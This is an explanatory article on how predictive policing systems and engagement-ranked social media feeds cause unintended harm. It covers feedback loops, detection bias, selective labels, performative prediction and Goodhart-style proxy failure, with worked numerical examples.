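# Unintended harm from predictive policing and recommendation systems

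## How predictive systems learn, and how they can harm without anyone intending it

A predictive system is software that uses past records to estimate an unknown outcome, and the estimate guides a decision. Email services use such systems to catch spam, and banks use them to judge who will repay a loan. Police forces have used them to forecast where crime will happen and who will be involved in it, and social media companies use them to choose which posts each user sees. Critics blame the police and social media uses for unintended harm.

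### From records to decision

Most current predictive systems rely on machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in a large set of past cases and applies them to new ones. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, explains the method with a spam filter. Engineers start with a set of old emails. Each email has features, which are facts that might help with the prediction, such as its phrases and the sender's address. Each also has a label, which is the recorded outcome that the system learns to predict. In this example, a person has marked each email as spam or not spam.

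Training is a search in which the computer adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's guesses fit the labels as closely as possible. The objective is the quantity that the search maximizes or minimizes. For a spam filter, it might be the number of wrong guesses. The finished filter takes an unlabeled email and estimates the probability that it is spam. Somebody has chosen in advance what happens next. For example, any email above 95 percent goes to the junk folder.

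People more or less agree on what spam is, but in other cases no file records the thing an organisation cares about, so the organisation has to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a company that wants software to pick out good job applicants. The company has to define "good" using something in its personnel files, and it might choose punctuality. If poorer employees live further from the office and traffic often makes them late, the software will give poorer applicants lower scores, including those who would have done the job well. Predictive policing systems commonly use arrests as a proxy for crime. Social media platforms usually measure what users value by their engagement, which is measurable activity such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time.

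### A police forecast

*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) traces attempts to identify where crime will recur back to the 1930s. The Dutch police used software to automate this work from October 2015 to December 2025. They describe its steps unusually clearly in the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* entry.

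The software divided each police team's area into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For every square it counted two things from police records: how many incidents of a given type of crime had occurred in or around the square over a 12-week period, and how many known suspects of that type of crime lived nearby. Those counts were the features. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model, turned them into a probability. With just these two features the formula is

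p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂))

where x₁ is the count of incidents, x₂ the count of suspects, and p the estimated chance of another such incident in the near future. Training consists of finding the values of b that best fit what the police went on to record in past periods. The squares with a raised probability then appeared on a map, for up to four types of crime at once. Staff at the team's information hub combined the map with other police information and recommended where to send people, and officers could be more active in those squares at those times.

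Place-based forecasting predicts where and when crime will occur. The best-known commercial product of this type, PredPol, grew out of a collaboration between the Los Angeles police and a local university around 2010. According to a July 2026 review by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, PredPol's developers used a model of earthquake aftershocks to predict property crime in boxes roughly 500 feet across. Another method, risk terrain modeling, uses features of the surroundings such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings, so it can flag a place where nobody has yet recorded a crime.

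A person-based forecast predicts who will offend or become a victim. Chicago's police used one from 2012 to 2019, scoring residents from 0 to 500 on how likely they were to shoot someone or be shot. By 2016, more than 280,000 people had scored high enough to draw the department's attention.

Where officers patrol has a direct effect on the count of discovered crime, meaning offences recorded because police were present to see them, such as a drug sale on a patrolled street. It has less influence on the count of reported crime, meaning offences recorded because a victim or witness told the police, as usually happens after a burglary. This difference matters for judging the Dutch system. The Dutch justice minister, Van Weel (2026), told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’* that the system's data came from reports by citizens and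 businesses, supplemented until 2022 by neighbourhood statistics on matters such as income. The count of known suspects does not fit easily with that answer, since it depends on whom the police had identified.

Crime reports have gaps too. The Dutch police acknowledge in the register that a lack of reports does not always mean that police are not needed. Jorgensen and colleagues cite research showing that the chance of police learning about a crime varies a good deal with race, sex and age. Recording rules also affect crime counts. In the figures for England and Wales published in October 2026, robberies against businesses rose the most, after a change in how police were to record theft and violence in shops, according to The National's *Robbery, harassment and fraud rise across England and Wales* (2026). A model that used those counts without adjustment would treat a change in recording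 as a change in crime. Statisticians can partly check for this with surveys of the public, which can pick up offences that nobody reported. The Office for National Statistics' *Crime in England and Wales* draws on such a survey as well as on police records.

### A ranked feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, so outsiders can follow its steps too. When a user opens the feed, the software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026, *A Code-Level Audit of X*). Models then predict how the user would react to each post. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a last stage mixes in advertisements.

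To rank posts, the software uses a model to estimate the probability that a user will take each of several actions on a post, including liking it, retweeting it (passing it on to their own followers), replying, clicking on the author's profile and complaining. It multiplies each probability by a fixed weight, adds the results and sorts the posts by total. In the version that X published in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026). In August 2026, X published new weights that reduced the weight of a reply to 5.0.

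In this invented example, one post is a funny photograph and the other is a question about local schools. Only these three actions count, and the weights for likes and retweets stay at their 2023 values.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a retweet | Chance of a reply | Total with reply at 13.5 | Total with reply at 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.345 | 0.260 |
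| Question | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.435 | 0.180 |

The question ranks first with the old reply weight and the photograph ranks first with the new one, even though the predictions are the same. Li and Gao distinguish between estimating how a user will react, which is a forecasting task, and deciding how much each reaction is worth, which is a judgment by the platform. The platform would still have to make that judgment even if its model were perfectly accurate.

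Facebook's feed follows the same outline. In Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, which the company updated in June 2026, a lightweight model picks about 500 posts, further models predict such things as whether the user will scroll past, and a relevance score sets the order. Meta also surveys users on whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to predict what else they will find worthwhile. Still, engineers often use engagement to decide whether a change has worked. *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) describes a new recommender on TikTok (unrelated to X). Its developers compared groups of live users with and without it and reported gains of about 4.1 percent in engagement with the type of content it served and 0.01 percent in engagement overall.

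### Two flaws

Harm can enter this process at two points. The first is the records, which may misrepresent the world. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that wrote a program in the 1980s to sort its applications, using its own past admission decisions as training data. The people who made those decisions had been biased against women and applicants from immigrant backgrounds, and the program, working as designed, reproduced the bias.

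The other flaw is in the objective, which may differ from what people want. Cleaning the data does not fix this. The company that hires for punctuality has this problem even if its attendance records are flawless. So does a feed that ranks posts by likely replies, if users often reply to things they would rather not have seen.

Many systems have both the wrong objective and skewed data. A forecast that learns from arrests has the wrong target, because an arrest is a police action and many crimes lead to none. Its record of arrests is also skewed if officers have watched some neighbourhoods more than others. Feeds have a data problem as well as their better-known objective problem. The platform has reactions only to posts that it chose to show, and a post's position on the screen affects whether anyone stops at it. Meta lists position among the signals it uses to predict scrolling past. In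 both settings, the system's output can shape the next round of training data, creating a feedback loop. Sorting harms by flaw is still useful because fixing the data requires better records, while fixing the objective requires a different goal.

### What "without malicious intent" means

Harm without malicious intent means here that nobody who builds or uses the system aims at the harm. Those people may still have been careless or continued despite warnings, but showing that requires separate evidence. Other people may also have behaved badly, as when the medical school's selectors discriminated and the program carried their decisions forward. Misuse is harm that someone uses a system to cause on purpose. An accident is harm from a system behaving in a way its designers did not intend, though writers on AI risk dispute whether the word suits cases like these. The same kind of software can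 cause harm unintentionally or be misused. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office used an algorithm to list likely offenders and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes. Former deputies said their leaders had told them to keep up the pressure until the targets moved away or sued. If that is true, the office misused the system, even if its forecasts were accurate.

### Where the systems are in use in 2026

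In the United States, stand-alone police forecasting products have largely receded and prediction has moved into broader packages of police technology, according to the R Street Institute. The company SoundThinking took over the clients of Geolitica, formerly PredPol, and sells ResourceRouter, which it advertises as generating patrol assignments for each shift and beat. The police in Rocky Mount, North Carolina, use ResourceRouter, according to the Atlas of Surveillance's *Rocky Mount Police Department* entry. Agencies also still make predictions about individuals. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that US Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity to choose drivers for local police to stop, a story carried on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page.

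The Dutch police stopped using their system on 1 December 2025. Van Weel told parliament that its exact operational value had been unclear and that fixing its shortcomings would have taken more effort than was justified. According to the AI Justice Atlas, Dutch investigators still use a model to spot planned killings and kidnappings. The civil liberties group Statewatch reported that police forces elsewhere in Europe were developing and introducing place-based systems in 2025. The European Union's AI Act bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will offend. It classes other systems for predicting offences as high-risk and sets strict requirements for them.

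In February 2025, Amnesty International UK, which campaigns for a ban, counted at least 33 UK police forces that had used prediction tools, 32 of them for places and 11 for individuals. Biometric Update reported that the Home Office is putting £4 million into a map of England and Wales that would predict theft, knife crime and other offences, with rollout due by 2030. Yet the UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) does not list crime forecasting among the high-potential uses. The government has promised a public register of the AI that forces use, which should eventually replace campaigners' counts.

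Ranked feeds still order what people see on Facebook, X and TikTok, and the companies are now adding large language models, the technology behind chatbots. X has built its own model, Grok, into moderation and ranking, and Mark Zuckerberg has told Meta's investors that the company is merging such models with its recommendation systems. EU law requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one feed option that does not rely on profiling.

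### What each kind of evidence can show

Claims about these harms rest on several kinds of evidence, and much of the disagreement comes from using one kind to answer a question that requires another. A theoretical argument derives conclusions from assumptions. It can prove that a harm can arise without bad motives or programming errors, and identify the conditions under which it does. Determining whether Chicago or Facebook meets those conditions requires empirical evidence.

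Some of the evidence comes from simulations, in which researchers run a forecast or ranking rule on a computer, often with real data, and change one part at a time. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking to test different ways of combining the predicted reactions, and they note that audits and field experiments cannot alter individual components inside the algorithm. But simulated users and patrols follow rules that the researchers wrote, so the results apply to real people only as far as those rules match their behavior.

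Field experiments provide the strongest evidence of a system's real-world effects. Researchers randomly assign some districts or users to the system and compare them with the rest, so they can attribute a difference larger than chance would produce to the system. The findings are specific to the version tested, the length of the test and the outcomes measured. Experiments on feeds may also miss effects on a whole society, because people whose feeds change still live among people whose feeds don't. Police trials usually measure success by recorded crime, but extra patrols can alter what gets recorded.

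An audit is a study that tests a system in use by examining its outputs, usually from outside. Auditors can often test the system that affects people without its owner's permission. Bekavac and Mayer note that auditors can show that a system behaves in a certain way, but not why. Reading the code is of limited help because the published code may be incomplete, and outsiders cannot confirm that it is the code that runs. In X's release of roughly 615,000 lines, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that the company had not published.

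None of these methods shows what anyone knew. Finding that out requires inquiries, internal documents and court records, which can be slow to surface. In Los Angeles, basic facts about the police department's programs came out only after years of litigation over public records. Such sources can show who received a warning and what they did about it. They are a poor guide to how common a harm is, because cases reach a court or an inspector when someone has the means to complain, and many settle before a judge rules on the facts. When the writer of an internal memo blames an algorithm for some harm, the memo is good evidence of what the writer believed, but finding out whether the writer was right usually takes an experiment.

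## How biased records produce biased predictions: the theory

A forecast can mislead even if the software has no bugs and everyone using it is honest. Police detect some crimes more readily than others, and the outcomes of unchecked cases are unknown. A forecast can also create a feedback loop by changing where police look next. These problems often occur together, but a remedy for one may not help with the others.

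### Detection

The number of crimes in a police database equals the number that took place multiplied by the chance that police learned of each one. If two districts, North and South, each have 100 offences in a year, police might detect 10 percent of them in North and 20 percent in South, perhaps because people deal drugs indoors in North and on the street in South. The database would then hold 10 offences for North and 20 for South, and a model that fits it perfectly would forecast twice as much crime in South.

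Collecting more data doesn't help. After ten years the database holds about 100 and 200 offences, so the analyst has firmer evidence for the wrong ratio. The analyst can't detect the mistake from the database alone, because the counts would be the same if South really had 200 offences a year and police detected 10 percent everywhere.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac made the general point in a 2016 article that the AI Incident Database has archived: police databases are neither a full count of crime nor a random sample of it. PredPol's earthquake model depends on such records entirely. For each area it starts from a constant background rate and adds a boost for every past incident:

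predicted rate at time t = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the background rate, tᵢ is the time of past incident i, θ sets the size of the boost and ω sets how fast it fades. Incidents are the only input, so the model predicts where police will record incidents, which may not be where crime will happen, as *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) points out. Seismologists have less trouble with this than police, whose officers are not everywhere. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a critic's remark that seismographs are everywhere, so they pick up an earthquake wherever it happens.

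To correct for detection, an analyst has to estimate the detection rate from another source and divide the recorded count by it. *Surveying Residential Burglaries* (2012) does this with the US national victim survey, which estimated that victims reported 57.3 percent of burglaries to police in 2009. At that rate, a department that recorded 1,000 burglaries had about 1,745. A 7 percent fall in recorded burglaries the next year could mean that there were fewer burglaries or that the reporting rate had fallen to about 53 percent. But national surveys are too coarse to provide a rate for every 500-foot box on a police map, and they are little use for drug dealing, which usually leaves no victim to interview.

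Arrest data are filtered twice, because police must first learn of an offence and then make an arrest. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (2023) models the probability of each step separately. The first probability varies widely by offence. In the 2024 victim survey, police heard about 73 percent of robberies but 24 percent of rapes and sexual assaults, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* (2025). A forecast that pooled these offences would in effect count a robbery about three times as heavily as a rape or sexual assault. The same problem affects other proxies that count people's contact with an institution, such as spending on patients when a health system uses it to measure how ill they are.

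### Selective labels

The records used to predict what individuals will do often lack outcomes for some of the people in them. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, no one learns whether that person would have returned to court. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses this example to explain selective labels, the problem that outcomes are known only where an earlier decision allowed someone to observe them. A tool that predicts missed court dates can learn only from defendants whom judges released.

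*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the problem as

Y = Z × Y*

where Y* is the true outcome, Z is 1 if someone observed it and 0 if not, and Y is what ends up in the file. A zero in the file can therefore mean that nothing happened or that nobody looked. Testing a new system suffers as well as training it, because, as D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains, the test data come from the very decisions that the system is supposed to improve.

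Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, proved that a model trained on prejudiced decisions can reverse the prejudice, although people often assume it will copy it. The result depends on how the analyst treats the missing cases. They consider police searches for contraband, in which officers act partly on things that aren't recorded, such as how a person behaves.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 people. In each group, 20 people look nervous and 10 of those carry contraband, while 80 look calm and 4 of those carry it. The true rate of carrying contraband is therefore 14 percent in both groups. Officers search only the nervous people in group A, but they are prejudiced against group B and search everyone in it. The search records don't include whether a person looked nervous.

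| What the model learns to predict | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using searched people only | 10 of 20 (50%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |
| Contraband, counting unsearched people as carrying nothing | 10 of 100 (10%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |
| Whether an officer would search the person | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |

A model trained only on searched people rates group B as far safer than the other group, because prejudice led officers to search many calm people in group B who had nothing on them. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. If the analyst counts unsearched people as innocent, or trains the model to imitate the officers, the model inherits the prejudice. Rambachan and Roth found the same pattern in records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme after deleting some of the searches to simulate different degrees of prejudice.

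The reversal result assumes that officers honestly record what they find and have useful information that the file lacks. It is a real objection to the slogan "bias in, bias out", but I don't expect it to apply to many place-based forecasts.

Those forecasts are based on counts, and a square that nobody patrolled appears in the data as a zero, like the unsearched people in the middle row of the table.

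Retraining does not necessarily fix a model with selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a deliberately simple example, which can be pictured as lending. Every applicant would repay a loan. A tenth of them have some trait, and the model is so simple that raising its score for one group lowers its score for the other. If the model starts with even a slight preference for the small group, the bank lends only to that group, and everyone in it repays. Each retraining on those loans pushes the model as far as its settings allow towards predicting that the other nine-tenths would default. Because those applicants never receive loans, there is no record of repayment to correct the prediction. With outcomes for all applicants, the same training method would have scored the groups equally.

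Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping rejected applicants in the training data and assuming the worst about them within a plausible range, which someone has to know. They prove that the resulting model stays within a bounded distance of the one that full data would give, and that the bound tightens as the bank learns more outcomes.

### The urn

In the lending example, the bank's choices determine which outcomes it sees. Ensign and colleagues studied the same kind of feedback loop in police patrols, using a probability model called a Pólya urn. They assumed one officer, two districts and a database that contains only what the officer finds.

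The urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in North and a black ball for each crime on record in South. Every morning someone draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. They add another ball of the same colour only if the officer finds a crime. The mix of colours is the forecast, and it also sets each district's chance of getting the next patrol.

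Suppose first that the officer is equally likely to find a crime in either district. A district with two-thirds of the balls gets two-thirds of the patrols, which on average produce two-thirds of the new balls, so the urn has no tendency to drift towards an even split. The share of patrols in North fluctuates early on, then settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, Beta(r, b), where r and b are the starting numbers of red and black balls.

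If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. If it starts with the 10 and 20 offences from the detection example, South's long-run share averages 67 percent, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Starting with 100 and 200 offences cuts the standard deviation to about 3 points, so a longer history makes patrols more likely to stay close to the wrong share. By contrast, an officer who chose districts by tossing a fair coin would discover that the two districts were alike.

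Now suppose that a visit to North turns up a crime 10 percent of the time and a visit to South 11 percent of the time. Ensign and colleagues treat the correct allocation as one in proportion to crime, which would give South about 52 percent of patrols. Instead, South's share tends to 100 percent with probability 1, whatever the starting mix, as long as the urn has at least one ball of each colour. The next ball to go in is red with probability

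(red balls × 0.10) / (red balls × 0.10 + black balls × 0.11)

so South gets slightly more than its current share of the new balls. That raises its share of patrols, which raises its share of the next balls, and so on. The formula counts the gap in crime rates again at every step, when it should count once.

The proof establishes the long-run result but not how long it takes to get there. With rates as close as 10 and 11 percent, South would take over extremely slowly. Its records grow roughly as North's raised to the power 1.1, so if each district starts with 100 records, South's share reaches two-thirds only after about 300,000 new ones. A single officer would need around 8,000 years to find that many. With rates of 10 and 20 percent, South passes its correct share of two-thirds after about 400 new records and reaches 90 percent after nearly 9,000. Forgetting old records can also speed up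 the process. When Ensign and colleagues ran simulations on Oakland data, with old records fading and crime more frequent, one district had all the patrols within 1,000 simulated days. The 10-and-11 example is mathematically sound, but it is a poor guide to how quickly a real police force would go wrong.

People can produce this loop without software. *A Behavioural Theory of Discrimination in Policing* (Hübert and Little, 2023) models officers who form beliefs from crime statistics without allowing for the extra crime that heavier policing uncovers. The officers then over-police groups they wrongly believe commit more crime, even if they have no animus towards them. Because the mistake is in how officers interpret the statistics, scrapping a forecast would not correct it.

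### Bias that persists and bias that grows

Whether predictive policing amplifies bias, as critics often say it does, depends largely on how a force turns predictions into patrols. *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* (Oliveira, 2018) describes a general version of the urn, in which the chance that a district gets the next ball is proportional to nᵖ, where n is the number of balls it already has. This version assumes that every patrol is equally productive.

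- If p = 1, patrols are proportional to records. Early differences persist, but they have no tendency to grow.
- If p is above 1, patrols concentrate on the leading district more than its records warrant. One district eventually takes every new ball, even though crime is the same in both.
- If p is below 1, patrols are more even than the records, and the shares even out over time.

With 20 offences on record against 10 in the other area, South would get 67 percent of the next patrols at p = 1, 80 percent at p = 2 and 59 percent at p = ½. A hotspot policy, which sends officers only to the areas with the highest forecasts, is more lopsided than any of these. PredPol worked this way, according to Ensign and colleagues. The imbalance can also grow under proportional patrols, but only if officers find crime more often in one area than in the other, as with the rates of 10 and 11 percent.

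*Bias in Algorithms* (2022), a report by the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), describes simulations of two districts with the same crime rate, one of which started with 80 percent of the patrols. When patrols were allocated in proportion to recorded crime, the split stayed at 80 to 20. When naive Bayes, a simple machine learning classifier, set the allocation, the district that started with more patrols had all of them after about 40 weeks. Even when patrols were evenly split at the start, the classifier ended up sending all of them to one district. Over ten runs it picked each district five times, because the choice depended on random noise. FRA found that regularisation, a standard technique that keeps a model from making extreme predictions, helped somewhat, while cleaning up the historical data alone did little.

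### The repair

Ensign and colleagues also found that filtering the records before they reach the forecast stops the loop. When the officer finds a crime, the police keep the record with a probability equal to the chance that the officer would have been in the *other* district that day, so they are less likely to keep records from the district the officer was more likely to patrol.

Suppose the officer goes to North on 900 days out of 1,000 and to South on 100, and finds crime at rates of 10 and 11 percent. That gives 90 crimes in North and 11 in South. The police keep a tenth of North's records, which is 9, and nine-tenths of South's, which is 9.9. The ratio of 9 to 9.9 is exactly 10 to 11. In general, North gains records at a rate of

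(chance of visiting North) × (crime rate in North) × (chance of visiting South)

and South's formula has the same two visiting chances with its own crime rate. The visiting chances cancel when one divides the formulas, which leaves the ratio of the crime rates. Survey statisticians do something similar when they have interviewed too many people of one kind and give each of them less weight.

The repair needs no access to the forecasting software, so a police force could apply it to a commercial product. It discards 82 of the 101 crimes in this example, although weighting the records would avoid that. It also needs at least occasional patrols in every district, because there is nothing to reweight where police have not patrolled.

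The repair's main weakness is that it corrects for how often officers visit but not for how much of the crime they notice once there. If North and South have equal crime but officers find twice as much of it per visit in South, the repaired urn will end up assigning South two-thirds of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if records do not track true crime rates.

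### What reported crime changes

Real police databases also contain reported crime, which can come from a district with no patrol. Ensign and colleagues add these reports to the urn model by letting both districts contribute them every day, while only the district with the officer contributes crimes discovered on patrol. They derive a formula for where the patrols settle. The table shows its results for different weights on reports, assuming that people in both districts report crime at its true rate.

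| South's long-run share of patrols | Crime rates of 10% and 11% | Crime rates of 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to crime | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Discovered crime only | 100% | 100% |
| Reports have a tenth of the weight | 62.4% | 91.1% |
| Reports have half the weight | 53.6% | 73.2% |

Reports greatly weaken the loop but don't remove it. With equal weights and similar crime rates, the remaining error is about one percentage point, which few police chiefs would notice. The error is larger when the districts' crime rates differ more, which Ensign and colleagues observe is when a forecast is most useful. Their repair works here too, as long as the police apply it only to discovered crime and give reports from both districts full weight.

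By this reasoning, the Dutch police's system should have had a much weaker feedback loop than a forecast of drug arrests, because it drew mainly on reported crime. However, its count of known suspects was more exposed to feedback.

Residents' crime reports can also introduce bias. In FRA's simulations, when one district's residents reported crime at more than twice the rate of the other's and true crime was nearly equal, the district with slightly less crime could end up with most of the patrols. *All Cops Are Bayesian*, a study of how Colombian officers form beliefs about crime, cites evidence that people's willingness to report crime depends on police presence and trust in the police. If patrols make residents more willing to report crime, the additional reports can lead to more patrols in the same area, while heavy-handed patrols that discourage reporting would have the opposite effect.

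### Forecasts that change what they predict

In the urn model, a patrol affects what police record but not how much crime there is. Many predictions, however, change the outcome itself. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) starts from this example and builds a general theory. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it influences what it predicts.

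Ordinary machine learning fits a model to one fixed body of data. Here the data depend on the model. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the data that arise when a model with settings θ is in use, and they distinguish two meanings of a good model:

- A *stable* model has the smallest average error on the data that arise from its own use. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
- An *optimal* model has the smallest average error of all when each candidate is judged on the data that would arise from using that candidate.

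The models can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. The same arithmetic applies to a bank lending to two equally large groups of borrowers, who would default at rates of 60 and 40 percent if the bank's predictions had no influence. The bank's model predicts a default rate of 50 + θ percent for the riskier group and 50 − θ percent for the safer one. Because the predictions set interest rates, each point of θ raises the riskier group's real default rate by 0.2 points and lowers the safer group's by the same amount.

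The bank starts with θ = 10 and predicts that 60 percent of the riskier group will default, but 62 percent do. It retrains and predicts 62 percent, and 62.4 percent default. The next predictions are 62.4 and 62.48, and they settle at 62.5, where the model is stable because prediction and outcome agree. A different model is optimal, only in the sense that it has the smallest average squared error. It predicts 66.7 percent, and 63.3 percent then default. Its error is smaller because exaggerated predictions move both groups' default rates further from 50 percent, which makes outcomes easier to predict. The gain is tiny in this example, with the error falling from 0.2344 to 0.2333. The riskier borrowers are worse off under the optimal model than under the stable one.

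Retraining tends to find stable models. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to one if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the error measure is well behaved enough. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends convergence to a broad class of methods that update as data arrive, though the result may be a stable mixture of models. But a stable model is one whose own data can never show that a different model would have been better, as *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains. A bank could look at its 62.5 percent default rate and conclude that its forecast was right, even though its interest rates caused some of the defaults. Finding the optimal model is harder, because the bank has no data on what would have happened under models it never used.

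The bank's forecast and the urn's are both self-fulfilling, but in different senses. The bank's forecast makes more people default. When the urn's forecast sends every patrol to South, police record crime only there, while crime in North goes on unrecorded. Looking harder at North would reveal the error in the police forecast, but showing that the bank's forecast causes defaults would take an experiment with interest rates.

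A forecast can also make itself wrong. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of an epidemic forecast that prompts drastic public health measures and then looks too pessimistic because they worked. Patrols may likewise make a crime forecast look too high by deterring the crime it predicted. In the loan arithmetic, this changes the sign of the effect. If each point of θ *lowers* the rate in the riskier place by 0.2 points, successive forecasts go from 60 to 58 to 58.4 percent and settle near 58.3. If each point lowered the rate by more than one point, retraining would overshoot by more each time, and patrols would shift back and forth between places.

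Deterrence makes a forecast hard to judge from crime records. A quiet night in a flagged square could mean that the patrol worked or that the square was never dangerous. A police force that assumes the forecast was wrong may withdraw the patrol that was keeping the square quiet.

### Deterrence, more districts and more officers

The urn model ignores deterrence, and adding it can reverse the loop for some crimes. Suppose extra patrols in a district cut offences from 100 to 70 and raise the detection rate from 10 to 20 percent. Recorded crime rises from 10 to 14 while actual crime falls by 30 percent, so police following the forecast would send still more patrols. With detection doubled, records would fall only if patrols prevented more than half of the crime. For burglaries that victims report at a steady rate, records would fall along with crime, and police would send fewer patrols. A runaway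 loop is therefore more plausible for drug offences than for burglary. Field trials such as the one in Los Angeles are needed to measure how much patrols deter crime.

Using only two districts seems to matter less. Ensign and colleagues expect the same problem with more districts, and FRA found it in a simulated city of 25 neighbourhoods with equal crime. Five neighbourhoods had higher historical counts, and under a hotspot policy their forecasts kept rising for a year while forecasts for the others fell. Real crime patterns make the process less regular. Using Baltimore data, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found that amplification could subside for a while and then intensify again. FRA also cautions that its simulations are fully automatic, whereas people in a real police force interpret forecasts and can overrule them.

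Police can learn more when they send many officers to a district, because they can count how many find nothing. In *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018) assume that each officer catches one offender if any remain. If ten officers make six arrests, police know that the district had exactly six offenders, but if they make ten, police know only that it had at least ten. A forecast can correct itself if it treats ten as a minimum instead of the total. Elzayn and colleagues proved that a simple method of this kind escapes the feedback loop and converges to the best fair allocation, without ever sending large numbers of officers to a district just to collect data.

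Their proof requires the daily number of offenders to follow a known type of distribution, such as the Poisson, a standard model for counts of separate events. Reported crime in Philadelphia fitted a Poisson distribution well. They showed that without some such assumption, any method guaranteed to find a fair allocation must at some point send vast numbers of officers to each district in turn. The assumption that officers never miss an offender is harder to accept, since it rules out detection bias by definition.

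Ensign and colleagues want patrols in proportion to crime, but Elzayn and colleagues define fairness as giving offenders the same chance of arrest in every district. If officers stop people at random, equal chances require patrols in proportion to population, however much crime each district has. Even with perfect data and no feedback loop, a force could therefore still have no agreed answer about where to send its officers.

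## How a flawed objective produces harmful recommendations: the theory

A social media feed can do harm even if its records are complete and its predictions are accurate, because the quantity it maximises may differ from what users want.

### Three posts

Suppose a feed ranks three posts by their predicted chance of engagement. The next day, a researcher asks users which posts were worth their time. The numbers in this example are invented.

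| Post | Chance of engagement | Share of users who later call it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A quarrel between two celebrities | 30% | 15% |
| A friend's news about a new job | 20% | 70% |
| A guide to claiming a tax refund | 10% | 60% |

The feed puts the quarrel first and the tax guide last, but users later judge that the friend's news should come first and the quarrel last. We assume both columns are exactly right, so the feed's order contains no forecasting mistake.

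Engagement still provides some information about value. The friend's news scores higher than the tax guide on both measures, and across thousands of posts people probably engage more with things they value. Much of the theory is about proxies like this, which track value fairly well overall but can fail among the highest-scoring posts.

### Picking the highest scores

The simplest model treats a post's score as a sum:

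U = V + X

V is what the post is worth to the user, X is everything else that attracts engagement, such as curiosity or irritation, and U is the score. Statisticians call X the error, although nobody has measured anything wrongly. Assume that V and X are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained on imperfect scores, gives the expected value of an item with score u:

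E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If value and error have the same variance, a post with score u has an average value of u/2. A post that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and the other 2 is error.

If value and error each have a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring post out of the roughly 1,700 candidates for X's feed will score about 4.8 and be worth about 2.4. The most valuable candidate will be worth about 3.4, so the user misses the best post but still gets one far above the average of zero. In this model, a higher score always means a higher expected value. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, an essay on the ways proxies fail, calls this the most benign type of failure and notes that choosing the highest score is still the right policy.

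That conclusion depends on extreme errors being rare, as they are under a normal distribution. They are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose one post in 500 happens to start a pile-on, which adds 100 points to its score whatever the post is worth. A pool of 1,700 candidates will contain three or four of these posts, and they will take the top places. On average they are worth zero, the same as posts picked at random.

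Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the cut-off score rises, the expected value of the items above it approaches the average for all items, so selection gains almost nothing. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, expected value instead grows without bound. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* turns this into advice to optimise cautiously when errors are heavy-tailed and at full strength when they are light-tailed.

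Stricter selection can also reduce the value of what is selected. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) considers items whose value lies between 0 and 1 and whose scores contain errors that follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the selected items rises at first, then drops back to where it started. A low-value item needs a larger error to reach the cut-off, and under a power law, larger errors tend to overshoot by more. Near the top, items with higher scores therefore tend to have lower value.

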